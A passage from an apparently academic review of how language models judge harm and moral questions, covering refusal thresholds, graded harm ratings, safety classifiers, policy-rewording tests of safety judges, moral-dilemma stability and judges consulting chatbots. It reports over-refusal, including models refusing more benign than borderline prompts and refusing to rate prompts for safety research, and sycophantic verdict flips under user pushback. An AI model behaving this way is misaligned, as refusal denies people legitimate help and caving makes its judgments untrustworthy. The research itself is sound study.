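Here z converts a share into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0 and 0.84 becomes 1. The sensitivity, d′, measures how well the model separates harmful from harmless requests, and c measures how high its threshold for refusing is. A model that refuses 90% of harmful and 10% of harmless requests has a d′ of 2.56 and a c of 0. If it starts refusing 98% and 31%, c falls to −0.78 but d′ is almost unchanged at 2.55, so the model refuses many more requests without separating the two kinds any better. As the paper's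 title indicates, adding a blank image to a request is enough to move the threshold, even though the image contains no information about harm.

In *RefusalBench* (2026), refusal rates on the same set of biological research prompts ranged from 0.6% for three models, including Llama 3.3 70B, to 94.9% for Kimi K2.6. Across all models, refusals rose with the risk of the prompts, but GPT-5.5 refused more of the benign prompts (57.9%) than of the borderline ones (51.9%). The models learned from broadly similar text, so their concepts of harm are unlikely to differ enough to produce the 94-point range in refusal rates. Differences in safety training are a more plausible explanation.

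Two studies of models' internal representations support the distinction between judging harm and refusing. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that further training on harmless material weakened refusals in eight models, but a weighted sum of their internal numbers could still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), researchers transferred parts of OLMo-3's internal representation between closely matched prompts. As they transferred more, the effect on the model's judgment of harm rose to 0.66, while the effect on refusal levelled off at about 0.25. The model apparently represented more about harm than it used in deciding whether to refuse. A model that refuses abruptly may therefore still have a graded concept of harm, so experimenters should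 ask for harm judgments directly instead of inferring them from refusals.

### PluriHarms

*PLURIHARMS* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed comparison of models with graded human judgments of harm. The researchers took 5,692 requests from an existing safety test and had the language model DeepSeek-V3 write 11 versions of each on the same topic, at levels from 0.0 (benign) to 1.0 (clearly harmful). In a series about guns, the level 0.0 prompt is a question about how to buy one legally, the level 0.5 prompt concerns private sales with no questions asked, and the level 1.0 prompt is a request for a guide to smuggling. The full set contained 62,612 prompts, from which a search program chose 150 that covered many kinds of harm. The researchers favoured doubtful cases, so 84% of the chosen prompts came from levels 0.3 to 0.7.

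One hundred people in the United States then rated all 150 prompts from 0 to 100, in random order, imagining that an AI assistant had given a helpful and accurate reply to each. The instructions gave a question about the weather in Seattle as an example of 0 and one about trafficking children as an example of 100. Six additional prompts served as a check. The three clearly benign ones averaged 6.6 and the three clearly harmful ones averaged 92.0, so the participants evidently understood the task.

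The Spearman correlation between the intended levels and the human ratings was 0.59. Since a language model wrote the prompts to fit the levels, this also tests whether a model orders harms as people do. The correlation is lower than many of those for typicality, but two features of the design reduce it. First, most of the prompts come from the middle of the scale, and leaving out easy cases lowers any correlation. Second, the levels describe a prompt's place within its own topic. In the instructions to DeepSeek, the examples of level 1.0 prompts include a request for fake bad reviews of a café and a request for help with picking a lock without leaving a trace. People who rate the fake reviews as less harmful than the lock-picking lower the correlation, although they may agree with the order within each topic.

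The full collection contains 5,692 sets of 11 versions, each close to a sorites series. The final selection includes at most two prompts from any set, so it cannot show how ratings change along a series. Collecting ratings for even 20 complete sets would give applicability curves for "harmful" and a much better test of ordering.

People disagreed more about prompts from levels 0.4 to 0.8 than about the others, as expected if these are borderline cases. Part of the disagreement was about which dimensions matter. Ratings were higher for prompts about child harm, self-harm or crime, and lower for those about psychological or social harm. Features of this kind explained 27% of the variation in ratings. People with more experience of online abuse gave higher ratings, while men, liberals and more educated people gave lower ones. Personal traits on their own explained only 2% of the variation.

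### Error and its floor

Li and colleagues then had models predict the ratings of 50 of the prompts. Some models received no examples. Others received ratings of the other 100 prompts, either the group's averages or those of the person whose ratings they were predicting. WildGuard and SafetyAnalyst are specialised safety models, and the rest are general ones. The table gives the mean absolute error on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.25 means that predictions were off by 25 points out of 100 on average.

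| Model | No examples | Fitted to average ratings | Fitted to each person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.386 | – | – |
| WildGuard, yes/no label | 0.403 | – | – |
| WildGuard, probability | 0.364 | – | – |
| SafetyAnalyst | – | 0.361 | 0.311 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.263 | 0.254 | 0.196 |
| GPT-5 | – | 0.256 | 0.195 |

GPT-4.1's error of 0.263 looks large partly because people disagreed with each other. The researchers calculated each error against one person's ratings and then averaged over people, even for the models fitted to average ratings, so a single prediction for each prompt cannot have zero error when people's ratings differ. If half of the participants rate a prompt at 20 and half at 80, any prediction between those numbers has an average error of 0.30. Predicting the median human rating for each prompt would give the lowest possible error, but the published tables do not include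 that figure, so readers cannot tell how much room for improvement there was.

The results suggest that the error floor is not far below 0.25. All the general models fitted to average ratings, from three different companies, had errors between 0.250 and 0.273. They were probably approaching a common limit, though they might instead share the same mistakes. Giving GPT-4.1 a person's own ratings reduced its error from 0.254 to 0.196, so nearly a quarter of the error came from making the same prediction for everyone. Li and colleagues attribute this improvement to differences in values. Some of it could instead come from differences in how people use the slider, since a person who rarely moves it above 60 will also be easier to predict from examples of her own ratings.

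WildGuard's results are worse than they first appear. A random guess that is equally likely to fall anywhere on the scale has an expected error that depends on the human rating r:

expected error = 0.25 + (r − 0.5)²

If the researchers' random guesses were of this kind, their average error of 0.386 means that the squared distance of the ratings from the midpoint averaged 0.136. Answering "50" to every prompt would then have had an average error of at most the square root of that, 0.369. The error would probably have been a good deal smaller, because it would reach 0.369 only if every rating were equally far from 50. WildGuard's probabilities had an average error of 0.364, so they were probably no more accurate than a constant answer of "50", and its yes/no labels did worse than random guessing.

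WildGuard could still order prompts well despite these errors. Its developers trained it to separate harmful from harmless prompts, which pushes its probabilities towards 0 and 1. A model could rank all 50 prompts exactly as people do and still have a large error if it gave about 0.02 to everything below its boundary and about 0.98 to everything above. The correlation of 0.59 addresses ordering, one of the five tests of a boundary. The errors combine ordering with the position of the boundary and the width of the borderline region, so they can't show which of these a model gets wrong. The study did not test context or rewording.

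Safety training also interfered with the ratings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to give a rating in 11.3% of cases and Claude Opus 4 in 14.9%, although the prompt explained that the task was to predict a rating for safety research. If the models refused mainly the more harmful prompts, their measured errors would mostly reflect how well they rate the less harmful ones.

### Ranking harms

Ranking answers by harm avoids the question of how people and models use a rating scale. In *Can LLMs Rank the Harmfulness of Smaller LLMs?*, Atil, Gupta and colleagues (2025) had 17 pairs of students compare answers that three small models had given to 984 provocative prompts. The students gave 0 to any answer that was not harmful and ranked the others. GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the same. Measured by rank-biased overlap, which is 1 for identical rankings, the models agreed more with each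 other (0.70 to 0.79) than with the students (0.53 to 0.60).

Atil and colleagues conclude that the models do not perform as well as people. The evidence for this is weaker than it looks, because people also disagree with each other. On 85 prompts that two experts also ranked, students and experts agreed at 0.66, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with the students at 0.67. Claude agreed less with the experts than the students did, at 0.57. Because a 0 means "not harmful", the study also gives some evidence of where the boundary lies. People found harm more often than the models did. The gap was smallest for answers by the model MPT, of which the students called 61% harmful and Claude 56%.

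Jaipersaud and Creager (2026), in *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals*, tested whether one model, Qwen2.5-32B, orders harms consistently. They showed it pairs of harmful actions and measured the probability that it called each one the more severe. Then they gave every harm a severity score v, chosen so that the probability of ranking harm a above harm b was as close as possible to

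1 / (1 + exp(−(v_a − v_b)))

Eighteen harms make 153 pairs, and the scores predicted the preferred answer in 98% of them. A single scale could only work this well if the model's preferences had almost no cycles, in which a is worse than b, b worse than c, and c worse than a. Many of the comparisons were easy because the harms ranged from short delays to 100 deaths. The researchers report no human ratings of the same harms, so the result shows that the model's order is consistent but not whether people would rank the harms the same way.

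Such comparisons cannot locate a boundary, because adding 10 to every score would leave all the predictions unchanged. Asking which of two men is better described as tall has the same limitation, and so does UtilityBench. Its model judges saw four questions at a time and picked the ones where a wrong answer would do the most and the least damage, which settles five of the six possible comparisons in each group.

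Jaipersaud and Creager next made the model choose between committing a harm and abandoning a goal. Together, the severity of the harm and the importance of the goal explained 56% of the variation in its choices. When the researchers placed 94 of these dilemmas in fictional scenes, the order of the model's preferences stayed largely the same (Spearman correlation 0.69), but the gap between the scores for the two options moved by about 7.5 towards refusal. At a temperature of 1, that shift would turn an even chance of choosing the harm into about 1 in 1,800. The point at which the model would accept a harm thus depended heavily on the setting. This is evidence about the fourth test, context, but it concerns a decision to act, and nobody has shown that people's decisions would change by a similar amount.

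### Intermediate classes

Some developers have added a third label between "safe" and "harmful". The technical report on the Qwen3Guard classifiers (Qwen, 2025) uses "controversial" for content whose harmfulness depends on context or is open to dispute. People had labelled few such examples, so Qwen created more by training a strict model and a lenient one on different mixtures of safe and unsafe text. Where the two disagreed, Qwen labelled the text "controversial".

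This is an ingenious way to find the region where a classifier's boundary is easy to move, and it shows that the boundary's position depends on the mixture of training examples. In Qwen's tests, doubling the share of safe examples made a model more permissive about borderline texts. (The report then describes the strict model as the one with extra safe examples, so one of the two statements must be a mistake.) But the width of the "controversial" region depends on how different the two mixtures were, and may have little to do with which texts people find doubtful.

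Qwen's results also show that the boundary between safe and unsafe differs between human-labelled datasets, so such a classifier has no single human cut-off to learn. The largest classifier can count controversial texts as unsafe or as safe. On the Aegis dataset, it matched the human labels better when it counted them as unsafe, with an F1 score of 91.4 against 76.0. (F1 combines the share of flagged texts that are harmful with the share of harmful texts that the classifier flags.) On ToxicChat, it did better when it counted them as safe, with 82.8 against 68.9.

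Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) defined their middle class more strictly in *Reasoning Shield*. They labelled a model's written reasoning 0 if it was safe, 0.5 if it only hinted at a harmful method, and 1 if it contained instructions that someone could follow to do harm. Three experts agreed well, with a kappa of 0.75, compared with 0.22 in the medical study. The definition probably helped, because it replaces "harmful" with a question about practical detail. The researchers also left out any text on which no two experts agreed, and those texts may have been the best examples of vagueness.

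Other studies remove borderline cases in less obvious ways. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), two experts judged whether a counsellor's replies in 100 dialogues were harmful, and the researchers compared their verdicts with a model's severity scores. The model detected between 91.5% and 95.2% of the replies that the experts called harmful. But the comparison omitted every dialogue on which an expert was neutral, leaving 86 for the two experts' joint verdict, so it tested the boundary's position without the cases nearest to it. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), doctors placed medical errors in five classes, from no harm to death, and when two doctors disagreed, the researchers used the more severe class. This rule moves the boundary even if neither doctor's standard changes. If each doctor independently has a 30% chance of rating an error severe or worse,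 the final label will be severe or worse 51% of the time.

A better design keeps the severity score separate from the cut-off. In *FlexGuard*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) sorted 4,000 texts into five levels of severity and set the cut-off between safe and unsafe at three different places. The strict standard allows only benign texts, the moderate one also allows low severity, and the loose one allows everything up to moderate severity. This tests whether a classifier orders texts by severity and whether its boundary moves correctly when the standard changes. The researchers reset each open classifier's cut-off to suit the standard before testing it, which should have been enough if its scores followed severity closely. Yet Qwen3Guard's F1 score on users' prompts was 19.2% lower under the loose standard than under the strict one. GPT-5, which received the standard as written instructions,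 varied by more than 8%.

Part of that drop occurs because half of the texts are unsafe under the strict standard but only a quarter are under the loose one. A classifier that always caught 90% of unsafe texts and wrongly flagged 10% of safe ones would score 0.90 under the strict standard and 0.82 under the loose one. This effect could account for most of GPT-5's variation but less than half of Qwen3Guard's, so Qwen3Guard probably has trouble distinguishing moderate from severe harm. The human standard is also less independent than it seems, because the annotators corrected labels that a language model had proposed, which may have shifted their judgments of severity towards the model's.

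## Whether moral and safety verdicts survive rewording

The FlexGuard tests changed the standard for "unsafe" and checked whether a classifier's boundary moved with it. The complementary test keeps the case and the standard fixed and changes only the wording. A model's verdict should stay the same when only the wording changes, and it should change in the right cases when the standard does. Either test alone proves little, because a model that called everything harmful would never reverse a verdict after a rewording, and a model that answered at random would reverse many when the standard changed.

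Some verdicts near a boundary will flip even when the same question is repeated word for word, so each flip rate needs a baseline from repeated runs. Rewording also affects doubtful cases more than clear ones. If a new wording lowers the "yes" score by 1 relative to the "no" score, a 0.50 probability of "yes" falls to 0.27, but a probability of 0.99 falls only to 0.97. A set of doubtful cases will therefore produce a higher flip rate than a set of clear ones, even if the rewording shifts the scores equally.

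### Rewriting a safety policy

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) ran both tests on safety judges, which are models that read a written policy and a record of what an AI agent did, then call the agent's conduct safe or unsafe. The researchers kept the records fixed and changed the policy. Some rewrites only changed the sentence structure, replaced words with synonyms or moved exceptions to the front. Three people had to agree that each of these rewrites preserved the policy's meaning in six respects, including the strength of a prohibition and the verdict for unclear cases.

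The researchers also wrote a strict and a lenient policy. The strict one counts sharing user data as unsafe unless the user has authorised that exact recipient. The lenient one counts it as unsafe only if there is clear evidence that the user had not authorised the sharing or that it causes significant harm. All judges ran at temperature 0, and each read the original policy three times to measure how often its verdicts changed when the wording stayed the same.

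| Judge | Flips between identical runs | Extra flips from equivalent rewrites | Flips from strict to lenient policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 6.8% | 1.1% | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6% | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5% | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6% | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8% | 59.0% |

When the policy became more lenient, 515 of the 516 changed verdicts went from unsafe to safe, as they should. Loosening the policy reversed between four and eleven times as many verdicts as the equivalent rewrites did, even without subtracting the verdicts that changed between identical runs. Weng and colleagues' own figures therefore contradict their conclusion that judges react to meaningless rewrites and real changes with comparable strength and cannot tell them apart. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the five, the rewrites had no measurable effect.

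The smaller effect still matters for the other judges, since moving the exceptions caused 9.1% extra flips in DeepSeek and 6.4% in Claude Haiku. In one case, an agent had republished copyrighted health advice, and both human labels were "safe". DeepSeek gave the same verdict in all three identical runs and when the sentence structure was changed, but answered "unsafe" when synonyms were substituted and when the exceptions were moved.

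Some "equivalent" rewrites may have changed the meaning slightly. One original clause reads "The agent must not share private information without verified authorization." The synonym version refers to "confidential data" and "confirmed consent", but an official can authorise a disclosure without the consent of the person concerned. The version that puts the exception first states that sharing is acceptable once someone has verified the authorisation, which the original only suggests. A judge that reacts to such differences may not be careless but reading the wording too closely.

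When the researchers made a purely cosmetic change to the policy, adding a version number and a review note, between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts flipped in the four smaller judges. Of these 43 flips, 35 went from safe to unsafe. The rates include ordinary variation between runs, but that variation alone probably would not favour one direction so strongly.

### Clear and ambiguous records

ASSEBench, one of the two collections of records, has two human labels for each record, one under a strict standard and one under a lenient one. Weng and colleagues call a record clear if the labels agree and ambiguous if they differ.

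| Judge | Equivalent rewrites, clear | Equivalent rewrites, ambiguous | Looser policy, clear | Looser policy, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 2.7% | 3.8% | 58.7% | 70.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.3% | 4.0% | 31.3% | 34.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.7% | 3.3% | 68.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 21.5% | 25.9% | 30.0% | 50.0% |

The figures for equivalent rewrites are again the extra flips. Gemini's are high because every unreadable answer counts as a flip. Without those answers, its rate on clear records was about 6.5%.

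The researchers treat the last two columns as a sanity check because ambiguous records flipped more often than clear ones. But by their definition, loosening the standard changes the human label of every ambiguous record and of no clear record. Yet the judges reversed 30% to 68% of their verdicts on clear records. Only 17 of Claude Haiku's 64 flips were on ambiguous records, which made up a quarter of the sample, so random flips would have produced about 16.

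When the policy changed, the judges' verdicts shifted in the right direction, but often on the wrong records. The two policies may be further apart than the two human standards, since under the strict policy the judge must answer "unsafe" whenever it is in doubt. That could explain the extra flips on clear records, but not why the judges left between 22% and 66% of their verdicts on ambiguous records unchanged.

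Weng and colleagues put more weight on the share of flips that were "unreasonable", meaning that the record was clear and the rewrite was equivalent. This share ranged from 18% to 43% in the four smaller judges. It was 31% for GPT-5.6 Sol, although that model's verdicts changed no more often after a rewrite than between identical runs. Two thirds of its labelled records were clear and three of the five kinds of rewrite were equivalent, so flips scattered at random would have produced a share of about 40%. The extra flips on clear records, beyond those between identical runs, are a better measure.

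The results also do not support a fixed ranking of judges. With a second base policy, GPT-5.4 mini went from the fewest extra flips to the most, at 6.1%, while Claude Haiku fell to 0.5%.

### Retelling a moral dilemma

Everyday moral dilemmas contain more doubtful cases. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) tests how verdicts on them change when the story is retold. It uses 2,939 posts from "Am I the Asshole?", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was to blame. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged each post, blaming the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or giving no verdict. Another model then wrote eleven altered versions of each post, and the researchers compared each model's verdicts on these with its most common verdict in three runs on the original.

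| Change | Flip rate, average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial edits, such as a different place or one sentence less | 7.5% | 7.1–8.2% |
| Persuasive cues, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% | 10.0–12.1% |
| Change of narrative perspective | 24.3% | 17.2–30.2% |

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva attribute most of the flips after trivial edits to ordinary inconsistency, because three identical runs were not unanimous on an average of 8.3% of dilemmas. This "noise floor" is too high for the comparison, since a single new answer disagrees with the majority of three runs less often than the three disagree among themselves. If only two verdicts are possible, the rate is between a third and two thirds of the published floor, or roughly 3–6%. Trivial edits therefore probably had a small effect. GPT-4.1's flip rate of 7.3% exceeds even its published floor of 3.9%.

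The 24.3% figure combines two changes. One keeps the story in the first person, which is how people already write on the forum, but removes the forum's vocabulary and ends with "Am I at fault?" Its flip rate is 21.3%. The other retells the story in the third person and has a flip rate of 27.3%. Most of the supposed effect of perspective therefore appears even when the narrator stays the same.

The new question may explain much of it. "At fault" and "asshole" are both vague terms, but they have different boundaries. Someone who forgets a friend's birthday is at fault, but few people would call him an asshole for it. The retold versions produced more verdicts that blamed both parties or neither, as one might expect from a milder term. A fair test of perspective would keep the question and the answer labels fixed.

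Across all the altered versions, 42% of flips did not change whether the model found the narrator at fault, and for GPT-4.1 the figure was 72%. With five possible verdicts, a model can switch from blaming the other party to blaming nobody, and the narrator is innocent either way.

Flips were most common on dilemmas where a model's answers already varied. For 200 dilemmas, the researchers drew 15 answers from each model and calculated how evenly they were spread over the five verdicts, on a scale from 0 (always the same) to 1 (all equally common). The predicted chance of a flip rose from between 15% and 25%, depending on the model, at a score of 0.05 to between 35% and 55% at 0.4. Verdicts that blamed nobody flipped especially often. The paper gives their flip rate as 30.2% in one place and 54.0% in another, both far above the 8.9% for verdicts that blamed the other party.

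Changes to the instructions seem to matter even more. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed 22.8% of verdicts on unaltered posts, and moving the same instructions to the system prompt, a separate block of text that precedes the conversation, changed 22.5%. These figures come from a sample with equal numbers of each main verdict, so it over-represents verdicts that change easily. When the models received the post without instructions, 55% of verdicts changed. Part of that 55% is classification error, because another model had to infer the verdicts from open-ended advice, and two people who did the same agreed on only 66% of the answers.

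### Which changes may alter a verdict

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral choices shifted when the labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", even though the labels have no moral relevance.

Other small changes in wording alter the facts, and a model should respond to them. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, changed a word or two in 30 short scenarios and collected moral ratings from people and from models, including GPT-4o mini. A negative rating means the action was judged immoral.

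| Original wording → new wording | People's ratings | GPT-4o mini's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off an elder's beard "to shame him" → "to shave him" | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closed the elevator before an elderly "neighbor" → "mosquito" could get in | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Paid debts before buying "things for themselves" → "food for their children" | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |

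These three verdicts hardly moved, so a test of rewording alone would give GPT-4o mini a perfect score on them. The model did respond in other scenarios. Its rating rose by 1.35 when "broke the hand" of a wounded fighter became "took the hand", compared with 1.14 for people. Stronger models might take the mosquito into account, but any study of stability should also test changes in meaning, because a low flip rate can result from a model missing details.

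Many changes fall between these extremes. "This isn't the first time I've reacted this way", one of van Nuenen and Sachdeva's persuasive cues, is new evidence about the narrator. "I don't think I did anything wrong here" reveals the narrator's attitude but adds no fact about the conflict. In one post, a man had tried to talk his anxious girlfriend out of drinking caffeinated tea. When his closing question was replaced with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", the verdicts of three of the four models changed from blaming nobody to blaming him. Some readers would change their verdict too, because a man who asks whether he was wrong seems less overbearing than one who is sure he wasn't.

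*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that adding an emotion to a situation, with nothing else changed, shifted the acceptability ratings of seven models, and that the smaller models shifted more. In its main example, pride and fear moved a rating in opposite directions. Whether such a shift is an error depends on the story, since pride in hurting someone may be evidence of a motive but pride in an unrelated success is not.

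Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, tested changes of this disputed kind on 22 models. They used 302 dilemmas in which one of two actions breaks a moral rule. In one dilemma, a gang has kidnapped hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The first variation adds that killing him could prevent innocent deaths and further crimes. The second describes the hostages' terrified screams, and the third makes the hostages your own family. Each model answered each version 60 times at a temperature of 1, with three forms of the question and both orders of the options, so that format effects would largely cancel out.

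Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. Random instability would have pushed some up and others down. Sauter and Schirmer wanted to keep the outcomes the same, but "further crimes" is a new consequence, and anyone who cares about consequences should give it weight. The family version raises the old question of whether we may favour people close to us. Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not test irrelevant changes, so we cannot tell from the study how much adding an irrelevant sentence would have moved the verdicts.

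### Decisive models that reverse

Sauter and Schirmer also calculated the share of dilemmas for which a model's probability of breaking the rule was between 0.4 and 0.6. This share averaged 17% in models with fewer than 10 billion parameters and 6.5% in those with more than 100 billion. As expected, models with more near-even cases tended to reverse more verdicts. But DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4.1 had few near-even cases and still often reversed their verdicts when the story stressed consequences or emotion.

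The researchers interpret this as a real change in priorities, because the new information must have been strong enough to overcome a firm preference, but a steep boundary would produce the same pattern. For example, a model that switches abruptly from "not tall" to "tall" at 180 cm has almost no near-even cases, yet a small shift in its boundary can reverse a confident verdict. Near-even odds show how wide a model's borderline region is, but a case can lie outside that region and still be close to the boundary.

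An average shift doesn't show this difference, because a shift of 10 points could mean that every dilemma moved by 10 points or that one in ten reversed completely. In a dilemma about banning a controversial user from a social media platform, people's answers shifted moderately when the researchers spelled out the consequences, while some models switched completely from one answer to the other. For decisive models, disagreement among people is therefore a better guide to which cases are doubtful than the models' own odds.

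### Pushback from a user

A model's verdict can also change because somebody objects to it. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, studied this with about 760,000 replays on eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each replay contained a question, an answer (usually the model's own), one line from a user and a request to answer again. Control replays left out only the user's line, so the researchers could measure its effect by comparing how often models changed their answers with and without it.

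The moral questions were 240 short stories in which a narrator describes an action that the model has to call wrong or acceptable. To measure how doubtful each story was for each model, the researchers first asked the model about it 21 times. They then compared doubtful stories, on which at least 4 of the 21 answers went against the majority, with stories on which all 21 agreed. The effect was 39.7 points larger on the doubtful stories when the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, and 36.5 points larger when the user made a mild challenge that named no alternative verdict.

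The fairly confident opinion raised Claude Sonnet 5's flip rate by 25.5 points overall, but the effect was much larger on doubtful stories. The rate rose by 91.7 points on its ten most doubtful stories and by 17.5 points on those where all 21 answers had agreed. Claude Opus 5's flip rate did not change at any level of doubt.

The effects were smaller on unanimous stories, but there were so many of these stories that they contributed about half of the total effect in the three models that opinions moved most. In one such story, the narrator pours water on an open wound to clean it. Sonnet 5 called this acceptable 21 times out of 21 and again in the control replay, then called it wrong after the user gave an opinion. Twenty-one identical answers are compatible with up to a 13% chance of the other answer. But if the boundary of "wrong" were stable, one stranger's opinion should not be enough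 to make the model call first aid wrong.

Some changes of verdict are defensible on a borderline story. If usage fixes the boundary of a word, another speaker's verdict is weak evidence of where that boundary lies. Questions with a right answer show more clearly that a change can be good or bad. On arithmetic problems, pushback led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to recalculate, and it corrected wrong answers far more often than it abandoned right ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers more often than wrong ones when the user stated the opposite opinion.

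The wording of the objection also determined which models looked stable. Across ten of the models, rankings by response to opinions and by response to challenges were unrelated, with an average Spearman correlation of −0.01. An opinion moved GPT-5 mini by 38.1 points, while a mild challenge moved it by 4.7. For Haiku 4.5, the figures were 13.1 and 21.7.

Huang and Zhang asked both "Was the action wrong?" and "Was the action acceptable?" to check for a bias towards "yes" or "no". Without pushback, no model's bias towards either answer exceeded 6.6 points. Under pushback, the balance shifted towards "no" by as much as 26.4 points. An experimenter who asked only one of these questions could mistake part of that shift for a change in moral verdict.

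### What people do with the same changes

Only a comparison with people can show whether any of these flip rates is unusually high. Weng and colleagues' annotators judged whether two policies meant the same thing but did not apply each version to the records. People who call two policies equivalent when they see them side by side might still apply them differently a week apart. Neither Van Nuenen and Sachdeva nor Huang and Zhang report human answers to their altered posts or pushback.

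Sauter and Schirmer surveyed 132 people on 20 of their dilemmas. Each participant saw only one version of a dilemma, and they compared the share of people who chose to break the rule between versions. The table gives the average increase in percentage points. The models' figures come from 108 dilemmas, so the comparison with people is approximate.

| | Consequences | Emotion | Close relationship |
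|---|---|---|---|
| People | 8.3 | 10.5 | 12.2 |
| Open models | 11.1 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| Closed models | 9.1 | 7.7 | 6.3 |

Under these changes, the models were not generally less stable than people. They responded more to consequences than people did, and less to emotion and relationships. This difference may be partly because participants were told to go with their gut feeling.

People are known to be sensitive to framing. For example, they are less willing to sacrifice one person to save others by pushing him to his death than by killing him less directly. *A moral Turing test* found the same pattern in two versions of GPT-3.5, using dilemmas that 30 people also answered. Philosophers disagree about whether how directly the person is killed is morally relevant.

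Other evidence suggests that models overreact. Schröder and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Garcia and colleagues in which framing shifted models' moral judgments more than people's. Sauter and Schirmer cite a 2025 study by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, which found that models amplify human cognitive biases in moral decisions. Whether models react more or less than people probably depends on the change and the model.

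*Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* gave ChatGPT and Sonnet the exact wording, options and rating scales that earlier studies had used with people. Even with identical materials, a model may favour the first option or the letter A, which could distort the comparison, so the researchers ran supplementary checks for such preferences.

Comparing individual dilemmas requires far more people than Sauter and Schirmer had. They measured whether the dilemmas on which people's answers shifted most between versions were also the ones on which each model's answers shifted most. Of the 66 correlations, three for each of 22 models, only six exceeded 0.45, roughly the level needed for statistical significance with 20 dilemmas. But if the four versions were evenly distributed, only about 33 people saw each one, and the standard error of the human shift on a single dilemma was about 12 points, as large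 as the average shift. Even a perfectly human-like model could therefore have had a low correlation. Reducing that error to 3 points would take about 550 people per version.

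## Legal category terms and the use of models to find ordinary meaning

Courts, like safety judges, have to apply written rules to doubtful cases. A rule banning vehicles from a park clearly covers a delivery van, but *Speaking of Language* (Schneider and Anastasopoulos, 2026) also considers skateboards, wheelchairs and ambulances. A skateboard is doubtful because it is a borderline case of the word "vehicle". An ambulance is plainly a vehicle, but the people who wrote the rule may not have meant to keep it out.

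When a statute or contract doesn't define a word, many American judges begin with its ordinary meaning, which is what ordinary speakers would take it to mean. They usually rely on their own intuitions, hypothetical examples and dictionaries, and occasionally on surveys or large collections of text. *Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) quotes Chief Justice John Roberts as suggesting that the most useful method would probably be to poll 100 ordinary speakers. Such a poll would settle clear cases, but a borderline case might split 55 to 45, and the idea of ordinary meaning doesn't specify how large a majority is enough.

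### Judges who asked a chatbot

James Snell, a landscaper, faced a lawsuit over an accident involving a ground-level trampoline he had installed in a client's backyard. His insurer refused to defend him. A lower court agreed with the insurer that the accident did not arise from his "landscaping", as Judge Branch (2024) explains in the appeal court's opinion. Another appeal judge, Kevin Newsom, asked chatbots "What is the ordinary meaning of landscaping?" and described the results in a separate opinion. Their answers suggested that Snell's work was landscaping (Carrier Management, 2024), but this did not change the result. Snell lost because he had told the insurer in his application that he did not build recreational or playground equipment (Colorado Lawyer, 2026).

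Later in 2024, in *United States v. Deleon*, Newsom asked, "What is the ordinary meaning of physically restrained?" The dispute was about whether threatening someone with a gun counts as physically restraining them. In both cases he asked for a definition, which may not help much with a borderline case. Even if a chatbot correctly defined landscaping as improving the land around a building, the judge would still have to decide whether a trampoline with a retaining wall improves the land.

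A 2025 case in Washington, D.C., concerned common knowledge more than the meaning of a word. Niya Ross had left her dog, Cinnamon, in a parked car with the windows slightly open for over an hour on a day when the temperature reached 98°F (37°C). A trial court convicted her of animal cruelty. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Judge Uses ChatGPT* (2025) reports that the appeal court reversed the conviction, partly because the evidence did not establish how hot the car had become. In *Ross v. United States* (Shanker, Howard and Deahl, 2025), the majority insisted on evidence rather than appeals to common knowledge.

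Judge Joshua Deahl, who dissented, had asked ChatGPT whether it could say, beyond a reasonable doubt, that leaving a dog in those conditions "would raise a plain and strong likelihood of harming the dog". The National Law Review reports that it answered, "Yes, beyond a reasonable doubt". According to Law360 (2025), he also noted that ChatGPT distinguished this from leaving a dog outside on a cold day. This is useful evidence, because a program that called every risk to a dog unacceptable would not have distinguished the two cases. But the question combines three vague expressions, "reasonable doubt", "strong likelihood" and "harm", and one answer to one wording cannot show how close the case was to the boundary of any of them.

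### Arguments for and against

Newsom mainly argues that models should be able to predict how ordinary people use a word because the models learn from a "mind-bogglingly enormous amount of raw data", ranging from novels and dissertations to gossip magazines and comment threads. In *Snell*, he only asks his colleagues to consider whether models might inform their analysis, and in *Deleon* he describes them as a possible supplement to dictionaries.

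The legal scholars David Hoffman and Yonathan Arbel argued in *Generative Interpretation* (2024) that models could be a cheap and reliable way to find ordinary meaning. They held that a model does not have to be perfectly accurate if it is harder to misuse than the alternatives. This standard is sensible because judges can also choose a dictionary that supports the reading they prefer.

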